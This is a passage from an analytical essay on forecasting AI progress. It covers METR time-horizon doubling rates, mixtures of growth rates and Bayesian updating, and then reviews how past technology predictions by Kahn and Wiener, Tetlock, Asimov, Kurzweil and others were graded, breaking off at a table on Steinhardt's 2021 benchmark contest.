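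Other measures give other rates. *WeirdML* is a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of 4.8 months, or about 146 days, between June 2023 and February 2026. It shows no visible bend in 2024, but it includes very few earlier systems, and AI systems estimated most of the human times. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes METR's own data and asks up to what task length a system is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. It is the point where two success curves cross, at

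log₂(t) = (α − α_human)/(β − β_human)

As the AI system's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point moves outwards rapidly. Forecasters therefore have to say which horizon a doubling time describes before projecting it.

### A forecast close to the long trend

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She later explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised this only a little because it was unclear whether growth had sped up. Growing from her starting figure of about five hours to 24 would take a doubling every 177 days, and reaching 40 would take one every 133. She therefore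 gave about a 20% chance to growth as fast as METR's revised rate since 2023.

Her caution had some basis. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 estimates were each based on only a few systems.

Cotra withdrew the forecast on 5 March. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR revised this from an initial figure of about 14.5 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough to show where the system started to fail. Cotra gave more weight to the individual tasks than to the 12-hour estimate, since Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least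 some of the time. AI systems had also built a working compiler and other large programs that would take people weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured at all.

On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. All three projections for the end of 2026 are above that limit, so the tasks in use when Cotra made her forecast couldn't have shown which rate was right.

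Longer tasks may not fully solve this. Cotra pointed out that people can divide a month-long software project among themselves but can rarely split an hour of debugging. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. The measured horizon could then rise very fast without a matching jump in ability. She thought dividing projects this way probably wouldn't work completely, because doing it well is itself a long task.

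### Reasons for growth to slow or speed up

In February 2026, another forecaster predicted that growth would slow during the year and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. The argument started with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. Companies began using it heavily for coding and mathematics in 2024, when it took up a small part of their computing. They could therefore expand it much faster than their total computing, but only until it became a large part of the total.

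Suppose reinforcement learning uses 5% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Its share passes half after two years, and from then on it can't grow much faster than the total. On this argument, the horizon grows faster only temporarily, but the gain lasts. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, the horizon is about ten times higher than if it had doubled every seven months, and it stays about ten times higher after growth slows.

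Growth in total computing also has limits. The February forecaster noted that computing had grown three- to fourfold a year and that time horizons had historically grown at a similar pace. Sustaining that growth in computing beyond 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. But time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, which suggests that progress had depended less on computing than the older data implied. The limits on computing are a reason to expect slower growth around the end of the decade, but they have little bearing on 2026.

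The opposing argument is that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster that research must go to double the growth rate of AI ability. Ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Suppose compute keeps growing at its old pace. If compute and efficiency normally contribute equally, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before. If efficiency normally contributes twice as much as compute, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

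Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, with research output proportional to the square root of each, tripling output with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated a speed-up of four to nine times for researchers. She raised this to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve. By this calculation, doubling the pace of progress is hard, but the result depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and computing.

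If such help compounds, growth becomes faster than exponential. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 89 days, infinitely many doublings fit into 890 days, so a forecaster has to set a limit that the formula doesn't provide. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* found that METR's data on the 50% horizon support both kinds of growth almost equally, with weights of 0.55 for exponential growth and 0.45 for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

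### The predicted slowdown against the evidence

By late 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's data. According to Metavert, the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days in METR's October data file, almost the same as in January. However, that file had no new systems after May. On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

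Stronger evidence against a slowdown came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's systems had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval around this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

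METR measured the pace with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating how difficult the tests are and how capable the systems are. It can therefore cover more kinds of task than the time horizon does, but its points have no unit such as hours, so doubling the points gained per year needn't mean doubling anything else. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, put the recent trend on Anthropic's version at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that.

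The estimate depends on which systems it includes, and adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate, but he thought the unreleased models ruled this out. dprkay fitted a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. The distinction between a jump and a change in pace matters for a medium-term forecast because only the change in pace keeps adding to the result.

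Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The February argument may therefore have been right that reinforcement learning was giving a temporary boost, but wrong in its forecast because another cause took over.

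Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. In METR's November update, AI systems also designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Epoch AI likewise warned that tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. For September 2026, an extrapolation based on the Epoch index gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The companies' figures for real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and OpenAI's had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation. These measures aren't directly comparable. The 26.7 hours was converted from the index rather than measured by METR, and Naam acknowledges critics' replies that some of the real tasks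 may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to ignore. So far, the slowdown prediction looks wrong for well-specified tasks and untested for most other work, and its 2027 part is still unresolved.

### A mixture of growth rates

A forecaster who can't tell which rate will hold can put a probability on each and combine the resulting forecasts into a mixture. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gave 40% to the rate since 2019, 40% to the rate since 2023 and 20% to the rate since 2024. The long record and the tendency of fast growth to fade support the rate since 2019, while the arrival of reasoning models supports the other two.

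Each rate also needs a range of its own, since the starting value is uncertain and companies release new systems at irregular intervals. The example uses a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 accounts for a little over 0.5 of that. The probability that the horizon is below x hours is then

w₁Φ((log₂ x − log₂ 22)/0.7) + w₂Φ((log₂ x − log₂ 44)/0.7) + w₃Φ((log₂ x − log₂ 120)/0.7)

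where the w's are the three probabilities and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The median is the x at which the total reaches 0.5, and the ends of an 80% range are where it reaches 0.1 and 0.9. A spreadsheet can find all three by trial and error.

| Weights on 196, 131 and 89 days | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 30 hours | 14–87 |
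| 40%, 40%, 20% | 38 hours | 15–125 |
| Equal | 46 hours | 17–156 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 57 hours | 20–167 |

The median roughly doubles from the first row to the last, but all four ranges overlap heavily. Two forecasters who argue over the weights may therefore disagree less than their medians suggest. Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours is close to the median in the second row.

Forecasts that look further ahead should include hypotheses in which the growth rate changes. In three years, the horizon would grow 48-fold at the long-run rate and about 5,000-fold at the fastest one. If the fastest rate lasts one more year and the long-run rate then returns, as the argument about reinforcement learning suggests, the horizon would grow about 230-fold over the three years. A forecaster can give that path its own probability, and the causal arguments are most useful for deciding what that probability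 should be.

### Updating the weights

When new data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each rate's weight by the likelihood of the data under that rate, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The first test of the January weights was Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. METR's interval for it spans about 3.6 doublings, so the measurement error has a standard deviation of roughly one doubling. The table gives each likelihood relative to that of a rate that predicted exactly 12 hours.

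| Doubling time | Old weight | Prediction for Opus 4.6 | Likelihood of 12 hours | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 40% | 7.0 hours | 0.73 | 36% |
| 131 days | 40% | 7.9 hours | 0.84 | 41% |
| 89 days | 20% | 9.6 hours | 0.95 | 23% |

The reading was more than double that of Opus 4.5, but it hardly changed the weights, because the three predictions had not diverged enough in two and a half months for such a noisy measurement to tell them apart. Cotra's revision from 24 hours to over 100 was much larger than the headline figure could justify, so the evidence from individual tasks and large programs has to account for nearly all of it.

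With this much noise in a single reading, the predictions from the fastest and slowest rates differ by two standard errors after about 11 months. Predictions from the long-run rate and the rate since 2023 take more than two years to differ by that much. Combining readings from several systems would distinguish the rates sooner, but the gain would be smaller if the same errors in the tasks affected all the readings.

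Most evidence doesn't come with a likelihood, so the forecaster has to estimate one. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 judges the year's later evidence to be twice as likely under the 131-day rate as under the long-run rate, and three times as likely under the 89-day rate. The weights become 19%, 44% and 37%. A reader who disagrees with those ratios can change them and recalculate the weights.

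Bayes' rule can only shift weight among the hypotheses the forecaster has listed, and METR's assessment suggests one that isn't listed. If the doubled pace at Anthropic carried over to time horizons, a doubling time of about 90 days would fall to about 45. Without this hypothesis, the updated weights give median growth of about 8-fold over the next year, with 23-fold at the top of the 80% range. If the forecaster gives it a 20% chance and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the median rises to about 11-fold and the top of the range to about 280-fold. That upper end depends almost entirely on a rate METR has never measured in this series, so the forecaster should state that assumption next to the range.

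### Averaging the forecasts instead

Averaging the point forecasts is simpler, but the result depends on which quantity the forecaster averages. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, averaging the hours gives 50 hours, averaging the growth rates gives 41 and averaging the doubling times gives 34. These differences are small when the forecasts are close together, but compounding growth makes them large.

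Averaging the forecasts also hides how far apart they are. Centering the spread of 0.7 doublings on the average of 41 hours gives an 80% range of 22 to 76 hours, but under the forecaster's mixture the outcome has only a 55% chance of falling in that range. The chance of passing 100 hours is 15% under the mixture but 3% with the spread centered on the average, a difference that could change the decision of someone preparing for very capable systems.

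Averaging has a good record as a way of producing a single central figure. In the fourth M competition, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined several others. Simple averages often do as well as averages with weights calculated to be optimal, which the review by Petropoulos and colleagues describes as a long-standing puzzle. Errors in estimating the weights explain much of it.

Suppose two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.6. The best weights are 72% on the first and 28% on the second, which give an error variance of 0.92, compared with 0.97 for a simple average. A forecaster with a short record could easily reverse the weights, which would raise the variance to 1.12. Relative to the simple average, that loss is about three times the gain from the best weights. For the same reason, equal weights are a sensible starting point for a mixture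 when the forecaster has no clear evidence for other weights.

Averaging helps most when the forecasts make different mistakes. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has half the error variance of either one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average's error variance is only 5% lower. The three AI projections share most of their data and all start from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon. If the true horizon was half that, each projection is twice as high as it should be, and so is any average of them.

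## How dated technology predictions have turned out

The weights in the AI example came from judgement, and old predictions whose dates have passed give some idea of how far to trust such judgement. Researchers and amateurs have graded about two thousand of these predictions. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% to more than 80%, and differences in grading explain a good part of that spread.

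### Predictions for twenty years or more ahead

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how experts graded 100 forecasts. They gave a 1 to a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 to a good one that had come true, a 3 to one that hadn't happened yet, a 4 to one that was wrong, and a 5 to one that baffled them. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts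 to homes, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

Averaging the experts' scores can misclassify a forecast. If five experts give a 2 and three give a 3, the average is 2.4 and the forecast fails, although most of the panel thinks it came true. If four give a 1 and four give a 3, it passes, although half the panel thinks it didn't come true. These errors probably partly cancel out, and a futurist who later graded the whole list alone got a similar total.

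Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were right in computers and communication, but less than about 50% in every other field. Computing and communication were already improving steadily in 1967 and continued to until 2000, so anyone who projected those trends was likely to get many of the resulting products right.

Albright's explanation is plausible, but the list alone isn't enough to establish it, because some field would have done best by luck even if all nine had been equally easy to predict. If each field had contained 11 forecasts, all with a 45% chance of coming true, the best field would typically have got about two-thirds right, and there would have been roughly a one in eight chance of some field getting at least 9 of its 11 right.

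Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident, if Muehlhauser reads them correctly. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list more than 83%. Muehlhauser also considered a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%. At that probability, about 65 of the 100 innovations on the main list should have come true, 20 more than did.

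The two men had warned that the uncertainties are usually very large beyond five or ten years. They thought planners could forecast large aggregate trends further ahead than chains of unique events. Albright's results by field are consistent with this view.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, reported a much better record. They assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, covering unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare, and found an average accuracy of 0.76. That is nearly twice Kahn and Wiener's score, but the two aren't directly comparable, because an average accuracy score can give partial credit, while Albright graded each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as a pass or a fail. Armed forces also keep equipment for decades, which may have made some of the predictions easy. The assessment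 came out about a year before 2020 began, so the graders had to judge some forecasts before they were due.

### How accuracy changes with the horizon

The largest graded collection of technology forecasts comes from a project for the US Department of Defense and covers short, medium and long horizons. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how Carie Mullins and her team at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, built it. They extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by universities, companies and governments. Of these forecasts, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and by 2012 the team had found evidence to settle 1,055.

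*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports results from the project, including tests of whether accuracy depended on nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method, horizon, technology and publication type. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant influence. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than medium-term and long-term ones.

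Six of the eight methods did better than random guessing. Forecasts that used a good method and a short horizon were more likely to succeed, but Mullins's team couldn't build a useful model for predicting from a forecast's attributes whether it would succeed.

Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This makes sense because experts know which goals are feasible and who is working on them, while a measured trend shows how quickly performance or cost is changing. A forecaster can use both by estimating separately whether an event will happen and when. Suppose experts give a new kind of battery an 80% chance of ever reaching the market, and the cost trend implies a 60% chance that, if it does, it will get there within five years. The chance that it reaches the market within five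 years is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, so using either estimate alone would make the forecast too high.

Forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, so a forecaster can't improve them by adding a few years to every date. However, the comparison may have left out events that still haven't happened, since they have no known arrival date. If so, it missed some of the forecasts whose dates were most clearly too early.

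Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others. This separate set of forecasts supports Albright's result, but technology area overall had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, and the data didn't explain the difference. New Space Economy suggests that computing forecasts may be more accurate because computing leaves better numerical records to extrapolate.

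The team could determine whether a forecast came true for only about half of the assessable forecasts. This could bias the success rate upward, because events that happen tend to leave more evidence than events that don't. Suppose that 30% of forecasts come true, and that researchers can determine the outcome of 70% of those but only 40% of the failures. They will then have outcomes for 49% of all the forecasts, close to the actual share in this project, and will find a success rate of 43%. The bias would not change the ranking of methods if it were the same for all of them.

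Tests of political forecasts provide clearer evidence about the medium term, because the forecasters stated probabilities. In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. They also answered questions outside their own fields, where Tetlock counted them as non-experts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser's 2019 survey for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the scores from Tetlock's 2005 book. Short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead, and long-term ones usually three to five.

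| Forecasts | Calibration score | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination score | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

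Lower calibration scores and higher discrimination scores are better. The gap in the third column is the square root of the calibration score, and the last column converts the discrimination score at the rate given in the book. At three to five years, experts predicted slightly less of the variation than at one or two, and non-experts' probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Overall, forecasts were little worse at the longer horizon, but even the short-term ones were weak.

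People often cite the same project as evidence that forecasts are useless after five years. Tetlock contributed to this view himself when he wrote in 2015 that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". The scores did decline toward chance, but not far. In a later paper, he and his colleagues pointed out that the project had presented no data that could show whether forecasting beyond three or five years was futile.

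In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about whether particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over longer horizons where specialists had no short-range advantage. A forecaster who can't beat an informed outsider at five years therefore has little reason to expect to do so at twenty-five.

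Tetlock and colleagues say that the evidence is thin. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time to think, and the researchers chose questions where change is slow but possible. The result also depends on events that could easily have turned out differently. If Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, while a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

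Their paper also describes a way to check that probabilities for different horizons fit together. If an event has the same chance f in every period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A risk with a 5% chance of occurring in each five-year period has about a 10% chance of occurring within ten years and 23% within twenty-five. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. A forecaster who gives 5%, 6% and 8% for five, ten and twenty-five years is claiming, perhaps without meaning to, that the danger will mostly pass after the first five years.

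### The dispute over futurists

Writers who make bold predictions about the distant future have a poor reputation, and graders disagree about whether they deserve it. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that they mostly don't. He had commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because people admire them for their stories rather than for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored the fiction.

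Karnofsky counted only predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years. Most of these had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Arb then sorted the predictions into three groups: correct, incorrect, and ambiguous or near miss. Karnofsky's percentages exclude the third group, while the last column below counts it as incorrect.

| Predictions | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, third group left out | Correct, third group counted as wrong |
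|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Asimov, technology only | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |

This choice changes the results for the full sets by 4 to 9 points, and it determines whether Asimov's record on technology alone looks excellent or middling. The technology samples are also small. With 11 right out of 15, Asimov's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

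Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein got only 1 of 17. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would travel through time. Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor. He concluded that together they did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people who hadn't tried very hard.

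A harsher critic graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia and gave credit only for predictions that were right as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. These scores don't directly contradict Karnofsky's, which cover three other people. But several people have graded Kurzweil's predictions, so comparing their results can show how the grading rule affects the score.

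| Kurzweil's predictions | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 147 made since the 1990s, as counted by his business partner Peter Diamandis | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Made in 1999 about 2009, graded by volunteers | "True" or "weakly true" | about half |
| Made in 1999 about 2019, graded by volunteers | "True" or "weakly true" | about a quarter |
| The same 2019 predictions and grades | Average grade closest to "true" | 3% |
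| 59 from an online list, graded by the critic | Correct as written | 7% |

The third and fourth rows use the same grades for the same predictions. Counting "weakly true" as correct gives about a quarter correct, while requiring a prediction's average grade to round to "true" gives 3 out of 105. Readers who see only one of these figures will judge Kurzweil very differently depending on which one it is.

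The second and third rows come closest to a fair comparison of horizons, since one author made both sets of predictions in the same year. About half of the ten-year predictions were at least weakly true, compared with a quarter of the twenty-year ones. However, different volunteers graded the two sets, the predictions covered different subjects, and only one person graded all of the 2009 set. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reported the 2009 grades, thought that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware and biology and had done much better on software.

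The scores also depend heavily on what counts as a prediction. Arb marked one statement, that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, as clearly correct. The critic wouldn't have graded it, because nothing could prove it false. Vague wording can also count against a writer. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was "yours when you pay for it". Arb's grader treated this as a failed prediction of commercial space travel, but another reader took it to mean that the technology would be available if anyone funded it.

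Even predictions that seem to have come true need interpreting. In 1964, Asimov wrote that people would use telephone screens to see the person they were calling and to study documents and photographs. Karnofsky counts this as correct and impressive. Gizmodo observed that a generous reader will see a prediction of something like Skype while a sceptic will see less, and that the verdict probably depends on how much the reader likes Asimov.

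The critic's explanation for the failures matters more to a trend forecaster than the exact scores. The futurists tended to find something growing exponentially and assume it would continue, without understanding what drove it. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* in 1970, named several fast-growing trends just as they were about to slow down. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get much cheaper, but then predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005.

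Kurzweil's prediction about lifespans started from the wrong rate and assumed that the rate would accelerate. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. At his starting rate, the pace only had to roughly double. By the critic's figures, life expectancy was rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, so the pace had to more than triple worldwide and grow fivefold in the United States. Plotting the series would have shown a roughly straight line that was beginning to flatten.

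The critic found better records among people with deep knowledge of their subject. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing, and scored four and a half. But the critic had picked Yegge from memory as someone who had done well, while the futurists came from a ready-made list. Yegge was also predicting over a shorter period than most of them. His record is consistent with the idea that knowledge helps, but it doesn't show how much of the difference knowledge explains.

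Karnofsky and the critic disagree most about what the track record implies for present-day forecasts. Karnofsky noted that the science-fiction writers gave no probabilities and hardly any reasoning, and he expected more careful work to do better. The critic replied that careful presentation adds little if the result rests on a guess. In one long-range model of AI progress, changing the assumed improvement in computing per dollar moved the probability of transformative AI this century from 34% to 88%. Readers can test a forecast for this weakness by varying its main inputs, so they can judge each forecast separately.

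### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

In the Open Philanthropy survey, Muehlhauser tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been, and concluded that he could learn little from past exercises. Most of the reasons he gave also apply to the studies above.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. One 1964 forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The second could be right for any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even an exact forecast can be hard to grade. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the counts in two later sources differ substantially, and one includes only people aged 15 and over.

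Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but seriously overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Words such as "likely" are too vague to solve this. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

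Without a baseline, a success rate is weak evidence of skill. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who expected dramatic changes. Kahn and Wiener got about 45% right, which would be impressive if well-informed people in 1967 had expected a fifth of the list to come true, and poor if they had expected two-thirds, but nobody asked them. Karnofsky quotes Kott and Perconti's 76% next to a rate of 37% from another study, and thought both numbers were difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the predictions were.

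Some researchers compare forecasts with random guesses instead. This works for Tetlock's questions, because someone choosing blindly among three fixed answers will be right a third of the time. But an open-ended prediction that some technology will arrive in about 1995 has no obvious list of alternatives. Muehlhauser didn't find the Tauri Group's random baselines convincing, which weakens the finding that six of the eight methods beat chance.

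The forecasters may also have had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies seems ever to have checked their forecasts, and someone who doesn't expect a later check is freer to be vague or dramatic. Outsiders have sometimes done the checking. Albright assessed Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* assessed those in MIT's *Technology Review*.

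Muehlhauser then commissioned Mullins, whose team had become part of Bryce Space and Technology, to conduct a new study of long-range forecasts. It covered economics and population as well as technology, and was meant to include at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. The grading rule created new problems because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen.

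A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, about 3 points higher. But the rate had already reached 55% in 1985, and the study marked the forecast wrong because its date was too far off. Another forecast correctly described the antennas that would make up the deep-space tracking network in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the network had had those antennas since 1972.

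The rule could also be too lenient. Someone predicted that the world would have fewer than seven billion people in 2000, which isn't an event that could happen early or late. The study recorded many such forecasts as having a timing error of zero. Mistakes in both directions may leave the overall success rate about right, but they make comparisons between groups with different kinds of forecasts unreliable.

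Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend heavily on the rule used to judge it. In 1972, a forecaster said that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The yearly average at the Mauna Loa observatory rose from about 327 in 1972 to 370 in 2000, and reached 380 in about 2005.

| Grading rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Did it reach 380 by 2000? | No |
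| Error in the level in 2000 | 3% too high |
| Error in the rise since 1972 | About 25% too high |
| Error in the date | About 5 years early, or 18% of the horizon |

The error in the rise is the most informative of these for a trend forecaster, because the 1972 level was already known. A forecast of no change would have missed by 43 parts per million, while the actual forecast missed by 10. Someone who had promised to keep the level below 380 parts per million until 2000 would care only about the first row.

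Grading rules can also make accuracy seem to depend on a forecast's horizon, or hide that it does. One grader might allow an error of up to 30% of the horizon, which is about seven months either way for a two-year forecast and six years for a twenty-year forecast. Another might allow two years either way for both. If timing errors grow in proportion to the horizon, the first grader will find long forecasts as accurate as short ones, while the second will find them much less accurate.

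### Findings that survive these objections

There is no reliable overall success rate for dated technology predictions. Kahn and Wiener's predictions scored 45% and Asimov's 44%, but the graders used different rules, and the difficulty of the predictions is unknown. Averaging the two figures would not give the chance that a typical thirty-year prediction comes true.

Comparisons within a study are more reliable, provided that one set of graders applied the same rule to everything. Predictions about computing did better than others in both Albright's study and Fye and colleagues' analysis. This could still be because computing forecasts were less vague, or because they were easier and there was no baseline to account for that. They probably were easier, since a steady trend makes the next step more predictable, which would support Albright's explanation.

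The advantage of numerical trends in predicting dates is less certain. Nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random, so they may have used numerical trends mostly where progress was already regular. A forecaster who fits a curve to an irregular series can't count on the same benefit. The hindcasts of technology costs are better evidence on this point, because the researchers applied fixed rules to every series and compared the errors with a stated range.

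Several sources agree that forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but in Tetlock's data accuracy was only slightly lower at three to five years than at one or two. The evidence is much weaker for the upper part of the medium term, and consists mainly of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions, the long forecasts in the Tauri Group's collection, and a few dozen forecasters' answers to questions about borders and nuclear weapons.

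Overconfidence is the flaw in long-range forecasts with the strongest evidence. Muehlhauser's estimate of how overconfident Kahn and Wiener were doesn't depend on how hard their predictions were, because a person who says 85% should be right 85% of the time whether the questions are easy or hard. Kahn and Wiener would be well calibrated only if the panel had misjudged about 40 of the 100 forecasts, all in the same direction. A planner in 1967 would have done better to treat the computing innovations as likely and give most of the others at most an even chance.

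## How recent forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Old predictions about computing did well partly because computing improved at a steady pace. AI is a harder test of forecasting because its pace has changed in the past few years. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score AI systems. But people who predicted that AI would soon replace workers have mostly set the date too early.

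### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasts were made on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

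| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
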